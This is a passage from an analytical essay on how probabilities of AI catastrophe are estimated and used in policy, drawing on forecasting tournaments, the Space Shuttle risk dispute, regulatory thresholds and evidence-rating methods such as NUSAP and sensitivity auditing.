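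The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written explanations were mostly speculation, without quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record, even a good one offered as a reason for trust, can reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around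 a trillion with the Brier score.

These figures depend heavily on the two answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where both give the true probability, so luck on those questions cancels out. The test then needs on the order of 100,000 questions, or one or two thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Such a test is feasible, but skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to extinction by AI, so the main obstacle is still the lack of a reference class.

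Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it and because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. Where that burden lies is not evidence about the risk. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

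### Declining to estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is the weakest part of their argument. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, commented that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are likely to increase the risk, as the essay also claims. Englander asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, since claiming that they would increase it implies some model of the risk.

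A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to regulate it. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The rule is worth its price if the chance without the rule is above 0.4%. A government that rejects the rule to save money is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has estimated it. It could instead reject the rule on principle, because it thinks such a disputed danger can't justify restricting people. That position is coherent, but it means accepting a risk of unknown size.

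A probability alone would not be enough either, because the calculation also assumes that the rule halves the risk. Another reader of the newsletter pointed out that p(doom) doesn't specify what people are assumed to do about the danger, so it can't show how much a given policy would help. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops.

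When billions of lives are at stake, even a small guessed probability produces a large estimate of lives saved. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, discusses a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. If they reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but if he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the number is about 800,000. Nobody has measured how much the mathematicians can reduce the risk, so the eight million has no more support than the 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward would be infinite.

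### The Space Shuttle

A dispute at NASA shows how an official probability can be badly wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it. Before the first launch in 1981, NASA assured the public that the Space Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

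All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last flight returned safely. The chance of 24 safe returns was almost 100% on the managers' estimate and 79% on the engineers', so the record gave little reason to prefer either estimate. Once Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, the full record of 24 safe returns and one loss was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

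The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. A later NASA study, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16. On those figures, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%. According to NASA's paper *Shuttle Risk Progression*, analysts applied their latest risk model and lessons from 30 years of flights to the early missions. The estimates therefore benefit from hindsight and are still partly calculation, but they fit the record much better than the managers' figure.

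Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers' estimate of the risk of shuttle failure had authority because of who held it. Repeated flights eventually exposed the error, but only when a crew died. For an AI catastrophe, there may be no similar series of trials to show that an estimate is wrong.

### From a range to a yes or no

AI developers and regulators have so far mostly avoided numerical probabilities of catastrophe. In its safety report of August 2026, as Maxwell describes it, Anthropic says there is a "low" risk that AI could carry out research by itself with catastrophic results, and that it is less confident of this than before. The EU's Code of Practice accepts such words, and California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves the method of assessment largely undefined, as Jackson and colleagues note. No leading developer appears to require a published numerical probability of catastrophe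 before releasing a model. A word such as "low" avoids false precision, but it could mean one in 100 or one in a million, so nobody can compare it with a threshold.

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 0.5% a year for the blackout scenario, and a developer's model gives a 90% range from 0.1% to 2%. If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, the model implies about a 45% chance that the true risk exceeds the threshold. Whether the developer may release its AI system depends on which figure from that range the regulator compares with the threshold.

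| Figure compared with 0.5% | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.45% | Release |
| Mean | 0.68% | No release |
| Top of the range | 2% | No release |

Each of these choices is defensible, so the regulator should make one before seeing the estimate to prevent anyone from choosing a figure for the result it produces.

Even with a fixed rule, the developer has a lot of freedom in building the model. Suppose the rule uses the mean, and the developer assumes that one in 20 break-ins to the office network reaches the systems that control the grid. Changing this to one in 30 lowers the mean from 0.68% to 0.45%, and the developer is then allowed to release its system. Telling the two rates apart would take hundreds of break-ins, and the model implies only about two a year. An honest developer may still look harder for mistakes when the mean is 0.68% than when it is 0.45%.

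Once the developer has permission, people are likely to remember that the risk was "below the threshold" and forget the range. It would help to have a third possible result, "unresolved", for ranges that straddle the threshold. The regulator could then require stronger safeguards or better evidence.

### Safeguards against false precision

Publishing the range and the assumptions lets other people find mistakes, as Lorenz and Fritz did by reading their simulated experts' reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. But readers can easily miss these details, as many did with the reactor study. Valentine makes the same point about public statements. Even if a speaker explains that there are no good models before giving a number, people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation.

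One remedy is to attach a rating of the evidence to the number. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study the use of science in policy, developed a notation for this called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree). The pedigree describes where the number came from. The table applies the notation to Hubinger's estimate and to an invented failure rate for a pump.

| | Hubinger's estimate | Pump failure rate |
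|---|---|---|
| Numeral | More than 10 | 2 |
| Unit | % chance of human extinction within ten years | % of attempted starts |
| Spread | No upper limit given | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Assessment | Personal belief | 95% confidence interval |
| Pedigree | No stated model or data | 20 failures in 1,000 test starts |

Pedigree ratings make it harder to treat a guess like a measurement, but they are themselves judgements, and a number with a high rating can still be wrong.

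Sensitivity auditing, developed by the statistician Andrea Saltelli and others, extends sensitivity analysis to the people and purposes behind a model. Auditors ask who commissioned the model, who gains from its answer, which assumptions are unstated, and whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty. In the blackout example, varying the inputs would show that the result depends on the one-in-20 assumption. An auditor would also ask why the developer changed that figure to one in 30, and whether the developer had already seen the first result.

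Such questions are more likely to get honest answers if the reviewer doesn't depend on the developer. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, so that confidential details don't have to be either public or completely hidden. Outside reviewers found faults in both the reactor study and the US bioterrorism assessments, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed much in response. Review therefore seems good at finding errors, but someone must also have the power to get them corrected.

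This evidence comes from particular cases. Nobody appears to have compared the outcomes of decisions made with and without NUSAP or sensitivity auditing.

Regulators can also limit how a model is used, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with the reactor study in 1979. A similar limit would let a regulator use the blackout model to compare defences but not to decide on a release. Changing the figure from one in 20 to one in 30 reverses the release decision, but it doesn't change how the defences rank if each cuts the risk by a fixed percentage.
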